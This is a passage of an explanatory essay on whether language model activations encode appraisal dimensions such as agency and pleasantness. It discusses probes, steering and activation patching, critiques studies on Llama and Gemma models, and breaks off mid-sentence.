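# Appraisal dimensions in language model activations

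## Appraisal theory and the inside of a language model

Appraisal theories in psychology hold that a person's emotion depends on how they judge an event: whether it matters to something they want, who or what caused it, how sure they are of what is happening, and whether anyone can do anything about it. Each judgement is an appraisal, and each scale on which it can vary, such as control or pleasantness, is an appraisal dimension. The psychologist Magda Arnold introduced the term in 1960, and Richard Lazarus took it up a few years later in his work on stress and coping. In the 1980s, researchers including Ira Roseman, Klaus Scherer, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth drew up detailed lists of dimensions and began to test them.

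Large language models are programs that predict the next piece of a text. Given a short account of an event in someone's life, they can often name an emotion that fits. Researchers call this task emotion inference. Some have asked whether anything like an appraisal appears in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between the account and the emotion word.

### What people appraise

Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, in *Appraisal theories of emotion*, define appraisal as a process that detects and assesses what the environment means for a person's well-being, broadly understood to include their needs, attachments, values and current goals. People can therefore appraise the same event differently, and Lazarus, in *Emotion and Adaptation*, treats emotions as expressions of what an experience means to the person who has it. Zhan, Ong and Li (2023), in *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive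 Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*, give the example of someone who loses a job. She may feel regret if she blames her own avoidable mistakes, anger if she blames somebody's unfair decision, and relief if the workplace was toxic.

Most appraisal theorists accept five dimensions. Suppose a woman has worked for a year on a client's project and it has just failed. Goal relevance is how much the failure affects something she wants; it is high if her promotion depended on the project and low if she had already accepted another job. Goal congruence is whether the event helps or hinders what she wants. Controllability is how much someone can influence the event or its consequences, for instance by winning the client back. Certainty is how sure she is about what is happening or will happen. Agency is who or what caused the event, whether herself (self-agency), someone else (other-agency)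 or impersonal circumstances.

Changing only the cause can change the emotion. If the project failed because she forgot to file an application, she is likely to feel guilt. If a colleague forgot to file it, anger is more likely, and if a storm wrecked the site, sadness is. The other dimensions matter too. Lazarus proposed that people feel fear when an event is relevant to their goals, conflicts with those goals and is hard to cope with. That would describe the woman better on the evening before the storm than on the morning after.

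Some appraisal dimensions are easy to confuse. In *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, Ellsworth and Scherer (2003) distinguish control, which is whether people can influence an event at all, from power, which is whether the person herself can. They expect power to determine whether she responds to a threat with anger or fear. Both differ from predictability, since she might foresee a storm and be unable to stop it. They also distinguish pleasantness from goal congruence, since a favourite piece of music is pleasant in itself but can still hinder someone who is trying to concentrate.

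Theorists disagree about which dimensions to include. Scherer, and Smith and Ellsworth, include both novelty and intrinsic pleasantness, while Lazarus includes neither. Some treat goal congruence as yes-or-no and others as a continuous scale. These choices depend partly on how many emotions a theorist wants to tell apart, because two dimensions with two values each can separate only four. Zhan and colleagues use a taxonomy that condenses the dimensions in earlier literature to 24. It splits agency into responsibility of self, others and circumstances, splits control in the same way, and adds dimensions such as threat, loss, effort, fairness and familiarity.

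An older practice places emotions on two scales, valence (how pleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated it is). Fear and anger are close together on these scales because both are unpleasant and highly activated. Appraisal theory goes further and separates them by how the person interprets the situation.

### How good the evidence is in people

In *From Appraisal to Emotion*, Ellsworth and Smith (1988) report an experiment that directly parallels the failed-project example. They asked 240 Stanford undergraduates to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted one of ten descriptions, such as a time when they felt responsible for what was happening, or when circumstances beyond anyone's control determined events. The descriptions contained no emotion words. The students rated their appraisals and then rated, from 1 to 9, how well each of 25 emotion adjectives described what they had felt.

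Students who recalled situations they were responsible for or controlled rated their guilt at 5.00 on average and their anger at 4.51. When another person had been responsible or in control, the averages were 2.97 for guilt and 5.80 for anger. Guilt and anger both varied with agency as predicted, but students who felt responsible still reported a fair amount of anger, and most students reported a blend of emotions.

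The storm case has weaker support. Events beyond anyone's control did bring more sadness than events under human control (6.91 against 5.50). But students also rated them as more unpleasant and as involving larger obstacles, and tended to find them more important. When Ellsworth and Smith adjusted for the other appraisals, the difference in sadness was no longer reliable, which they attributed to those three ratings. The predictions about certainty had even less support. Ellsworth and Smith had found in 1985 that high uncertainty distinguished fear from other unpleasant emotions, but in their 1988 study the situations that students recalled as certain and as uncertain did not differ in emotion as predicted. The ratings also suggested that certainty about what is happening now is separate from predictability, which concerns what will happen next.

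In the 1985 study of 15 emotions, pleasantness accounted for more of the variation between emotions than any other dimension, but it did little to separate one negative emotion from another. Agency accounted for most of that separation. A method that detects only pleasantness can therefore look successful on a mixed set of emotions and still fail to tell guilt from anger.

Ellsworth and Scherer report that, across studies, the standard dimensions can be used to classify about 40 to 50 per cent of the emotions correctly. They also relay two objections to the methods. In most studies the same person reports both the appraisal and the emotion, so the link between them may be partly circular. Researchers can avoid this by writing scenarios and asking people what they would feel, but then the answers may reflect social stereotypes about emotions more than what people actually feel. The second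 objection also applies to language models, because a model trained on human writing could easily have learned those stereotypes.

### Cause, component or description

Even if certain appraisals reliably accompany certain emotions, the role of the appraisals is still an open question. On the causal view, appraisal triggers the emotional episode and determines its quality and intensity. The woman's judgement that her colleague ruined the project, on this view, produces her urge to confront him, her racing heart and her feeling of anger. Few theorists who hold this view think appraisal is the only possible cause, and most accept that these other changes affect the appraisal in turn.

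On a second view, appraisals are components of the emotion, and there is no point at which judging stops and feeling begins. Part of feeling fear, for example, is feeling uncertain and unable to cope. Ellsworth and Scherer point out that a person is already in some sense emotional after a single appraisal, because merely registering something new changes attention and bodily state. They add that the emotion then shifts as the person makes further appraisals.

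The third position is the most modest. In *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, Moors writes that some theorists, including Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony, have given up the causal claim and kept appraisal dimensions as descriptions of the regularities between situations and emotions. She finds this puzzling because, if the same dimensions describe both the situation and what the person feels, some mental process presumably leads from one to the other.

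Experiments have not settled the matter, and Moors explains why settling it that way will be difficult. Psychologists cannot observe an appraisal directly and have to infer it from responses. Researchers also disagree about which episodes count as emotional, and a theorist who denies that appraisal is necessary for emotion can accommodate a case in which the emotion occurs without it.

The descriptive position would be enough for emotion inference. A reader who knows that people tend to feel guilty about harm they caused can name the woman's emotion without sharing it, and a program could in principle use the same regularity. Whether a given program does so through anything like an appraisal is a separate question. Experimenters are better placed to answer it for an openly available model than for a person, because they can inspect and alter the numbers the model computes.

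### How a language model turns text into activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Each layer then adds to this vector twice. Researchers call the changing vector the token's hidden state, or the residual stream.

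An attention unit computes the first addition from the hidden states of the token itself and of the tokens before it, giving more weight to some than to others. This is how information moves from one place in the text to another. A feed-forward unit computes the second addition at each position separately. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, write the work of one layer on one token as a sum, which in simplified notation is

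$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + u + m,$$

where the two $h$ are the token's hidden state before and after the layer, $u$ is the output of the attention unit and $m$ that of the feed-forward unit. Any of these vectors, at any token and layer, is an activation. Since a layer adds to the previous hidden state and does not overwrite it wholesale, what an early layer contributes can survive into much later ones, although a later layer can also cancel it.

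After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine which token comes next. To study emotion inference, Tak and colleagues write the prompt so that the next token should name the emotion, and compare the scores of a fixed set of emotion words. In the account "I missed the deadline and the project failed," the word "I" can help "guilt" outscore "anger" only if attention brings information about who missed the deadline to the last position.

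### Directions, probes and steering

Training sets the numbers in a hidden state, and nobody assigns them meanings, so no single number necessarily represents self-agency. Many researchers instead work from the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many numbers, and an activation further along it represents the concept more strongly. Tak and colleagues adopt the hypothesis but list it among the limitations of their work because it still needs firmer support.

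A linear probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a property from activations. For an appraisal $a$, such as other-agency, it computes an estimated rating

$$\hat{r}_a = \mathbf{v}_a^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b_a,$$

which means that it multiplies each number in the activation $\mathbf{x}$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant $b_a$. With an invented activation of only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (1, 0, 2) and a constant of 3, the estimate is 2 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 6. Researchers choose the weights so that the estimates come close to human ratings of the same texts, and then check them on texts that they held back. The list of weights $\mathbf{v}_a$ is the appraisal vector. A probe for emotions yields an emotion vector for each emotion in the same way.

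A probe can only be as specific as its training data. In the recollections that Ellsworth and Smith collected, ratings of unfairness correlated with ratings of agency about as strongly (0.40 on average) as the agency ratings correlated with one another (0.41). A probe for other-agency trained on texts like these could score well by responding largely to unfairness, and the score would not reveal this.

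Steering changes a model's hidden state along a direction, which can be the same one a probe reads. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of the chosen vector to the hidden state at some layer, or subtracts it to push the other way, and the remaining layers continue from the result. In the small example, adding the weight vector (1, 0, 2) once changes the activation to (3, −1, 2.5) and raises the probe's estimate from 6 to 11. That rise follows from the arithmetic and would occur with any probe, good or bad. The change in the model's output is more informative, for example whether the model now answers "guilt" for an account where it had answered "sadness".

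### Three claims about a model

"The model understands appraisals" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a model can rate appraisals correctly in words. Zhan and colleagues had two trained annotators rate 241 posts from a Reddit forum about COVID-19 on the 24 dimensions, from 1 to 9, with a written reason for every rating. They then put the same questions to several language models. Human evaluators found ChatGPT's reasons as good as the annotators', and sometimes better, while the open models did poorly. These were 2023 models, so their failures don't show what current models can do. A more lasting difficulty is deciding which ratings are correct. On the posts that both annotators rated, their scores differed by 1.7 points on average, and they marked around four posts in five as not mentioning fairness at all.

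A second claim is that the model's activations carry appraisal information. A probe that uses them to predict human ratings on unseen texts supports this claim. The claim can be true even if the model never outputs an appraisal rating, and it can be true for uninteresting reasons. For example, an activation that retains a trace of the word "storm" carries some information about agency, whether or not later computation uses it.

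The third claim is that the model uses the information when it infers an emotion. Neither good ratings nor an accurate probe can establish this. A model might infer guilt in some other way and then, if asked who was responsible, infer self-blame from the guilt. Ellsworth and Scherer note that in people, too, one can predict appraisals from emotions as well as emotions from appraisals. Evidence of use has to come from interventions such as steering, and the pattern of the effect matters as much as its size, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model's answers. The evidence is stronger if a push towards self-agency raises guilt in particular and a push towards other-agency raises anger.

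Even successful steering would leave part of the psychologists' dispute unresolved. It would show that the output changes when an experimenter shifts the activations along a direction, but the model may ordinarily produce its answers another way. The direction may also contain part of an emotion vector, so steering "agency" would partly steer guilt or anger directly. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals in the models they studied may only correlate with emotions, or that emotions may influence appraisals instead.

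## Reading appraisals from each layer

To test whether activations carry appraisal information, researchers need texts already rated for appraisals. Tak and colleagues used crowd-enVENT, a collection of short event descriptions that Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger introduced in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (2023). The dataset's design limits what the probes can establish, because every writer knew which emotion to describe before rating any appraisals.

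### The events and their ratings

In 2021 Troiano and colleagues recruited 2,379 native English speakers online. In each questionnaire, participants recalled a real event that had made them feel a specified emotion and described it by completing a sentence such as "I felt anger when…". The questionnaires covered twelve emotions, with another version for events that had caused no particular emotion. The texts average about 20 words. Participants then rated how far each of 21 statements applied to the event, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). "The event was caused by my own behavior" measures self-agency, and the same statement about somebody else's behavior measures other-agency.

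One participant wrote "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" for pride and rated the event 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency. Another wrote "A housemate came at me with a knife" for fear and rated it 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency.

The collection has 6,600 descriptions and 21 appraisals, but Tak and colleagues describe it inconsistently. Their main text gives 6,800 descriptions and 23 appraisals, while their appendix lists 21 appraisals and gives counts per emotion that add up to 6,000. The incorrect numbers are probably slips. Troiano and colleagues report 6,600 and 21, with 275 texts each for guilt and shame and 550 for each of the other eleven labels. The University of Stuttgart's *Appraisal-based Emotion Analysis* page, where the dataset's creators distribute it, also gives 21 appraisals. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal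 Ratings* (2025), which reuses the data, confirms both figures.

The 21 statements cover goal relevance, goal congruence, agency and control, but not certainty. Troiano and colleagues tested a statement about certainty but dropped it because the ratings hardly varied. People who can write about an event have usually understood what was going on. The closest remaining statements are about whether the writer could have predicted the event and whether they anticipated its consequences. A probe trained on crowd-enVENT can therefore provide evidence about predictability, but not about certainty as appraisal theorists use the term.

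Troiano and colleagues also gave 1,200 of the texts to new readers, five per text, after replacing the emotion words with dots. The readers picked the writer's emotion about half the time. Their appraisal ratings differed from the writers' by 1.57 points and from one another's by 1.48 (both root mean squares, which give large differences extra weight). Readers therefore agreed with each other more than with the writers, and this gap was among the widest for the responsibility of others and of circumstances. Part of what the writers reported is not in the texts, so no model could recover it from them.

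Some dimensions are also much easier to judge from a text than others. In an earlier project that Troiano and colleagues cite, three trained annotators rated a smaller set of event descriptions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.89 for pleasantness, 0.63 for the writer's own responsibility, 0.58 for the writer's own control, and only about 0.3 for effort, attention and certainty. Probe accuracy would probably vary across dimensions too, whatever the model computes.

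### The task and the agreement filter

In their main prompt, Tak and colleagues ask for the emotions in the contexts that follow and give two solved examples, the birth of a first child (joy) and the death of a dog (sadness). The new text comes next, and the prompt ends where the answer should begin. The smallest model rarely gave the writer's own label when it could answer with any word, so they restricted the answer to the 13 labels in the dataset.

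On this restricted task, all ten models agreed with the writers in about 40 per cent of cases or more. The human readers agreed in about 50 per cent, and chance is around 7 per cent. The models therefore did fairly well on a task that people find hard, especially since they were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

For the rest of the study, Tak and colleagues kept only the texts on which the model and the writer agreed, which left at least 2,700 per model. This is sensible because they wanted to study how a model infers emotions, and these are cases where it demonstrably does. But the filter also removes texts where the model gives a reasonable answer that differs from the writer's. For example, one writer felt joy because they had "finally mastered a song i was practising on guitar", and all five readers called it pride. If a model also answered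 pride, the filter would remove this text from its sample. The remaining texts will lean towards events with a conventional emotion, and Tak and colleagues acknowledge that some emotions end up with few examples.

The filter also creates a subtler problem, because it keeps only texts in which the model's answer is the same word as the writer's label. Any activation that determines the answer therefore also identifies the label, which indicates a good deal about how the writer probably rated the event.

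### The probes and their layer profile

Tak and colleagues took three activations from the last token of the prompt at every layer: the output of the attention unit, the output of the feed-forward unit, and the hidden state. They trained separate probes on each. The emotion probe is a classifier,

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{W}$ has one column of weights per emotion, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ contains one score for each of the 13 labels. The highest score is the probe's guess.

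The appraisal probes have the linear form already given and estimate a rating instead of choosing a label. There is a separate one for each appraisal at every layer, because nothing guarantees that the direction for other-agency is the same in layer 5 as in layer 10. Tak and colleagues scored each probe by its $R^2$ on texts that they had held back from training:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \hat{r}_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2}.$$

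Here $r_i$ is a writer's rating, $\hat{r}_i$ is the probe's estimate and $\bar{r}$ is the average rating. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. It is essential to test the probes on texts held back from training, because the hidden state in this experiment has 2,048 numbers and each appraisal probe therefore has 2,048 weights to fit on a few thousand texts at most. With that many weights, a probe can match its training ratings closely without having found a pattern that holds for other texts.

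The appraisal scores are low in the early layers and rise towards the middle. After about layer 10 of 16, Tak and colleagues found no significant improvement in any dimension. In discussing this plateau, they describe the appraisal signals in the later layers as strong but don't give scores for individual dimensions or rank them. The result supports the claim that appraisal information is readable by the middle of the network, but it doesn't show whether, for example, the probe for predictability performs nearly as well as the one for pleasantness.

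These results all come from one model, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the ten that Tak and colleagues studied. They used it for their detailed analyses to save computation. They trained emotion probes on all ten models but appraisal probes only on this one, so they did not test whether the layer profile for appraisals holds in the other nine.

A low score in an early layer also needs careful reading, because the layer may contain information that a linear probe cannot extract. When Tak and colleagues replaced the linear emotion probe with a small neural network, accuracy in the early layers rose considerably, although it still peaked around layer 10. They did not report a similar comparison for appraisals, but the same caution applies.

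### Where the model settles on an emotion

The emotion probes' performance also levelled off around the middle layers in all ten models. Tak and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, to check that these layers contribute to the answer.

Suppose the model answers "fear" for the housemate with the knife and "pride" for the strawberry cobbler. The experimenter runs the cobbler text again but replaces the activation at the last token with the one recorded from the knife text. If the model now answers "fear", the recorded activation carried enough information to determine which emotion the model names. In the comparison across models, Tak and colleagues replaced activations in five neighbouring layers at a time because smaller changes had less effect on larger models.

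Patching hidden states in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B had no effect, but patching them from about layer 10 onwards usually transferred the emotion. Success in the last layers is unsurprising, because by then the hidden state contains nearly everything the model will use to produce its answer. The results for the separate units are more informative. Patching the attention outputs worked only around layers 9 to 11, and patching the feed-forward outputs worked in slightly later layers. Patching either near the end of the network did little. In a more detailed test on 200 pairs of texts, some failures moved the answer to an emotion similar to the intended one.

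Tak and colleagues suggest that attention units in a few consecutive layers collect emotional information from the rest of the text and bring it to the last token, where the feed-forward units process it further. The attention patterns fit this. In the early layers, the last token draws mostly on syntax. Layer 9 is the first where the words it attends to most include emotionally important ones from the story.

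Tak and colleagues also ran knockout experiments, replacing activations with zeros or with random numbers of the same overall size. Knocking out the attention output at layer 10 clearly reduced accuracy, and did so more than knocking out the feed-forward output there. Removing attention outputs in later layers made almost no difference, even at every token, apparently because the model had already retrieved the relevant information from the text.

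As a control, they kept the prompt format but asked for the first word of each text instead of the emotion. The attention units in the final layers mattered most for that task, so the peak in the middle isn't just an effect of the prompt's layout. But the control is weak, because naming the first word requires no understanding of the event. A better comparison would ask for something else that has to be inferred from the story, such as where it took place or whether the people in it knew each other. Without that comparison, it remains possible that the model infers most things about a text in its middle layers, including emotion.

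### Emotion features that form later

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) interpret the middle layers differently in *From Syntax to Emotion*. They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, versions of which are also among Tak and colleagues' ten models. They used 9,870 texts from four collections, including crowd-enVENT, and limited the task to six emotions.

Shu and colleagues examined what is active in each layer without training a probe for a chosen concept. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features selected from many thousands. Each feature comes with a short description of the kind of text that activates it. They kept the most active features for each emotion, grouped the descriptions into 82 topics, and had a language model sort most of the topics into syntax, concepts and emotion.

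In all three models, syntactic features appeared first, followed by concepts such as events, roles and situations, and then by explicitly emotional features. Shu and colleagues therefore argue that a probe that succeeds in the middle layers is probably detecting concepts that accompany an emotion, and that the emotion itself mostly forms in later layers.

Their main example is a text about an aeroplane that hit turbulence and suddenly dropped. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, a feature for stunts and action sequences was active at layer 16. It influenced a feature for evacuations and emergency responses at layer 17, which influenced the first feature specific to fear, at layer 18. A probe at layer 17 could well have predicted "fear" from the emergency feature alone.

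The two studies differ more in how they interpret the measurements than in the measurements themselves. Shu and colleagues trained their own emotion probes on the sparse features, and these also improved steadily through the middle layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe first separated positive from negative emotions, at around layer 5. It reliably distinguished fear and sadness from anger after layer 13, and disgust from anger only after layer 17. It still confused surprise with joy at the final layer.

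The patching results fit either reading. A hidden state that represents "emergency on a plane" would transfer fear to another text just as well as one that represents fear, provided later layers can derive fear from the emergency. The knockout results are harder to reconcile with a late emotional phase. Tak and colleagues found that even the feed-forward units became dispensable "to some extent" after the critical layers, but if those units were turning concepts into emotions, removing them should impair the model's performance. The phrase "to some extent" leaves room for some late conversion, and neither study measured how much.

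Shu and colleagues have evidence that the late features affect the answer. They learned small adjustments to the strength of selected features in Gemma-2-2B and measured emotion recognition with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Adjusting only the concept-phase features raised the average F1 from 0.55 to 0.57, while adjusting only the emotion-phase features raised it to 0.63.

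However, their phases depend on how they distinguish concepts from emotions. They classify a layer-16 feature for "expressions of emotional conflict and interpersonal relationships" as a concept. With a looser definition of emotion, the last phase would start earlier.

### Whether appraisals come first

If a model inferred emotions the way causal appraisal theories describe, it would first work out who was responsible and what could be done, then use these appraisals to infer guilt or anger. In Llama 3.2 1B, the readability of both appraisals and emotions stops increasing at around layer 10. This neither supports nor refutes the idea that appraisals come first.

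One reason is that Tak and colleagues trained the appraisal probes only on the last token. By their account, attention carries information from the story to this token at around layers 9 to 11. Suppose the model computed self-agency several layers earlier, at the words "I forgot to file the application", and guilt somewhat later, at the end of the sentence. If attention then carried both to the last token at layer 10, the probes would detect them at the same layer. Detecting the difference would require appraisal probes at every token of the story.

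The opposite order would also fit, with the model inferring "guilt" directly and then inferring self-agency from it. Human readers also seem to infer the emotion directly at times. When one of Troiano and colleagues' participants wrote only that they had felt something when going into hospital, all five readers answered fear. But their appraisal ratings differed from the writer's by 2.08 points, far more than usual, because the text doesn't say whether this was an accident, a planned operation or a visit. Troiano and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes recognize the emotion in a text without recognizing the appraisals.

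Experiments with older text classifiers also leave the matter open. The project with the three trained annotators built programs that detected appraisals reliably, but *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) reports that none of the project's models predicted emotions better with appraisals than without. Troiano and colleagues, using a much larger collection, later found that joint models improved emotion classification. Appraisals can apparently help, but a program can also do reasonably well without being given them.

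Shu and colleagues come closest to establishing an order, because they switched features off and measured the effect on later ones. In the turbulence example, the emergency feature feeds the fear feature. But "emergency response" describes the content of an event, while appraisal theory is about how someone judges it, such as whether the passenger could do anything or whose fault it was. No category in their scheme corresponds to such judgements.

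Their overall results are also less suggestive than the example. Of the 105 features in Gemma-2-2B that most influenced the answers, only 28 came from the syntactic and conceptual phases. Of those, 22 were shared by more than four of the six emotions, and most of these 22 related to syntax. If the model derived emotions from appraisal-like judgements, one might expect some middle-layer features to push towards a particular emotion, such as guilt or anger. Their selection method may have missed such features because it ranked features by average effect. A feature that matters a great deal in a few texts could rank below a punctuation feature that matters slightly in all of them.

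A more direct experiment would remove the appraisal directions from the hidden state just before the emotion becomes readable and check whether the emotion still forms. The reverse experiment would remove the emotion directions and check whether the appraisals remain. Tak and colleagues call appraisals a foundation for the model's emotion representations, but they base this on the angles between the two sets of directions. The layers at which probes can read appraisals and emotions do not add support for that claim.

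### Probes that may be reading the emotion label

A high score from an appraisal probe doesn't prove even that the activations carry appraisal information. The probe could detect the emotion, or merely whether the event was pleasant, and predict the rating that usually goes with it.

The design of crowd-enVENT makes this easy. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021), a study of ways to collect appraisal ratings, found that knowing the emotion can guide how annotators interpret an event and which appraisals they then assign. The writers in crowd-enVENT had recalled their event to fit a given emotion, and the rating statements came afterwards. Their average ratings differ sharply from one emotion to the next, as these figures from Troiano and colleagues show:

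| Emotion | Pleasantness | Expected positive consequences | Own responsibility | Others' responsibility | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Anger | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Guilt | 1.6 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Sadness | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Fear | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

A rough calculation gives the minimum $R^2$ a probe could reach by using only the emotion label. Ratings between 1 and 5 cannot have a variance above 4. The average pleasantness ratings of the 13 labels, weighted by their number of texts, have a variance of about 1.8. Predicting each label's average for every text with that label would therefore give an $R^2$ of at least 0.44 on the full dataset. The minimum is 0.14 for own responsibility and 0.06 for predictability. The real figures are probably higher, because ratings rarely vary as much as the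 scale allows. A respectable $R^2$ for pleasantness is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything beyond the emotion label, and the same $R^2$ for predictability would be stronger evidence.

Separating one appraisal from another can be just as hard. Across the 13 labels, average pleasantness and average expectation of positive consequences correlate at about 0.99. Appraisal theorists have good reasons to distinguish pleasantness from goal congruence, but a probe trained on these ratings could confuse the two with almost no increase in error. Agency is easier to separate from pleasantness, because anger and guilt are both unpleasant but differ widely in who was responsible.

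One way to check whether a probe detects an appraisal, and not just the emotion, is to test whether it predicts differences in appraisal between people who reported the same emotion. For example, two writers might both feel guilty, one because she forgot a friend's birthday and the other because she won a promotion that her friend had wanted. The first might rate her own responsibility 5 and the second 2. A probe that detects self-agency should give the first writer a higher estimate, while one that detects only guilt would give both the same estimate.

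The same idea works for all the emotions at once if one changes the baseline in the formula for $R^2$:

$$R^2_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \hat{r}_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r}_{e(i)})^2},$$

where $\bar{r}_{e(i)}$ is the average rating among writers who reported the same emotion as writer $i$. A probe that only recognises the label and guesses its average now scores 0, and anything above that has to come from differences within an emotion. To rule out pleasantness as well, the baseline could be a prediction from the emotion label and the pleasantness rating together.

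Tak and colleagues do not report a check of this kind, and Shu and colleagues did not measure appraisals. The data for it already exist. The texts that the agreement filter discarded would be especially useful, because in them the model's answer differs from the writer's emotion. If a writer reports joy and the model answers "pride", one can see whether the appraisal probe's output is closer to what the writer reported about the event or to the ratings typical of pride.

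A low score on such a test would be ambiguous, since a text of 20 words may not reveal how responsible the writer felt. It is fairer to compare the probe with the readers who rated the 1,200 shared texts than with a perfect score. If readers can tell which of two guilty writers felt more responsible and the probe cannot, either the model does not represent the difference or the probe fails to detect it. If readers cannot tell either, the probe's failure provides little evidence about the model.

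## How appraisal directions relate to emotion directions

Probes for other-agency and anger each yield a vector in the same activation space, so researchers can measure the angle between the two. If a model organises emotions by appraisals, its anger vector should point partly along the other-agency vector and partly against the pleasantness vector. Tak and colleagues found roughly this in Llama 3.2 1B, but the pattern was strongest in the layers where their appraisal probes performed worst.

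### Cosine similarity

Tak and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity. For an appraisal vector $\mathbf{v}_a$ and an emotion vector $\mathbf{w}_e$ it is

$$\text{sim}(a,e) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_a^{\top}\mathbf{w}_e}{\|\mathbf{v}_a\|\,\|\mathbf{w}_e\|}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Dividing by both vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors that point opposite ways score −1, and vectors at right angles (orthogonal) score 0.

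Suppose the other-agency vector is (1, 0, 2) and the anger vector is (2, 1, 2). Their dot product is 2 + 0 + 4 = 6 and their lengths are about 2.24 and 3, so their cosine similarity is about 0.89. A guilt vector of (−2, 1, 0) would have a similarity of −0.4 to the same other-agency vector, and a surprise vector of (2, 5, −1) would have a similarity of 0. Doubling the length of any of these vectors would not change the similarities.

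Each hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large almost always have a cosine similarity within about 0.05 of zero. But two probes trained on the same texts are not independent, so random directions are too lenient a baseline for judging their similarity.

### The pattern in Llama 3.2 1B

Tak and colleagues plotted the similarities between the emotion directions and two appraisal directions, pleasantness and other-agency, at every layer. They describe the arrangement as psychologically plausible throughout because it resembled the human averages, in which anger goes with high other-agency and low pleasantness. The similarities were largest in the early layers, started to shrink around layer 10, and were close to zero in the last layer. They suggest that appraisals and emotions separate as later layers specialise.

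The appraisal probes predicted the ratings poorly from the early layers. The weights of a poor probe are a poor estimate of any appraisal direction, so we can learn little about appraisals from their angle to the anger vector. Cosine similarity doesn't reflect a probe's accuracy, so a probe that explains 2 per cent of the variation in ratings can score as high as one that explains 60 per cent.

A non-linear probe might find more appraisal information in the early layers, but that would not support the result, because cosine similarity compares only linear directions.

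### Why weak probes might line up

One possible explanation is that both probes respond to the same few words. If information about the word "died" reaches the last token early on, it helps predict both sadness and low pleasantness. A few such words would account for little of the variation in ratings, so the appraisal probe would score badly, but its weights would still resemble those of the emotion probe.

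Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, provides evidence that individual words carry a good deal of this structure. He studied the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which Google had not trained to act as an assistant. Following a design Anthropic had used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, he had Claude write 205,200 short stories covering 171 emotions, then derived a vector for each emotion from Gemma's average activations.

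Hollowell then repeated the procedure without running the model, using only the fixed vectors that Gemma assigns to tokens before the first layer. The resulting vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The main axis of variation among the 171 emotions correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.72 at layer 31 of 46. The stories were supposed to avoid naming their emotion, and none of the 300 he checked named it, which suggests that much of this structure comes from other words in the stories.

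However, Hollowell averaged activations over most of each story, while Tak and colleagues used only those at the last token of the prompt, which receives little information from the story in the early layers. His result shows that word-level cues exist, but not that they reached the early-layer probes in Llama.

Overfitting could also produce the pattern, even if the early layers contained no information about the story. With so many weights to fit, each probe will pick up some chance patterns. If both probes were ordinary linear regressions, one could write

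$$\mathbf{v}_a = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{r}_a, \qquad \mathbf{w}_e = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{y}_e,$$

where $\mathbf{r}_a$ lists the appraisal ratings of the training texts, $\mathbf{y}_e$ marks which texts have the emotion label (both measured from their averages), and $\mathbf{M}$ depends only on the activations. If the activations are pure noise, $\mathbf{M}$ scrambles both lists in the same way, and the cosine similarity of the results comes out close to the correlation between the lists. The anger label correlates with high other-agency and low pleasantness in the data. Two useless probes would then reproduce the human pattern.

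Tak and colleagues' emotion probe is a classifier, so the argument applies only approximately, and nobody has established how much of the early alignment it explains. A simple check would be to train the emotion probes on half of the texts and the appraisal probes on the other half. Chance patterns would then differ between the two sets of probes, while a direction that the model uses for both emotion and appraisal would still appear in both sets.

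### What near-zero similarity means

Tak and colleagues describe appraisals and emotions as "fully decoupled" by the final layers. Their results count against a strong reading of this claim, because their probes still recovered appraisals from those layers. An accurate pleasantness probe gives joyful texts high scores, and an accurate emotion probe gives the same texts high scores for joy. The outputs of the two probes must therefore be correlated, whatever the angle between their weight vectors.

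This is possible because activations contain redundant information. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are always equal. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads one of them and a probe with weights (0, 1) reads the other. Their cosine similarity is 0, but they give the same answer for every text. The correlation between two probes' outputs is

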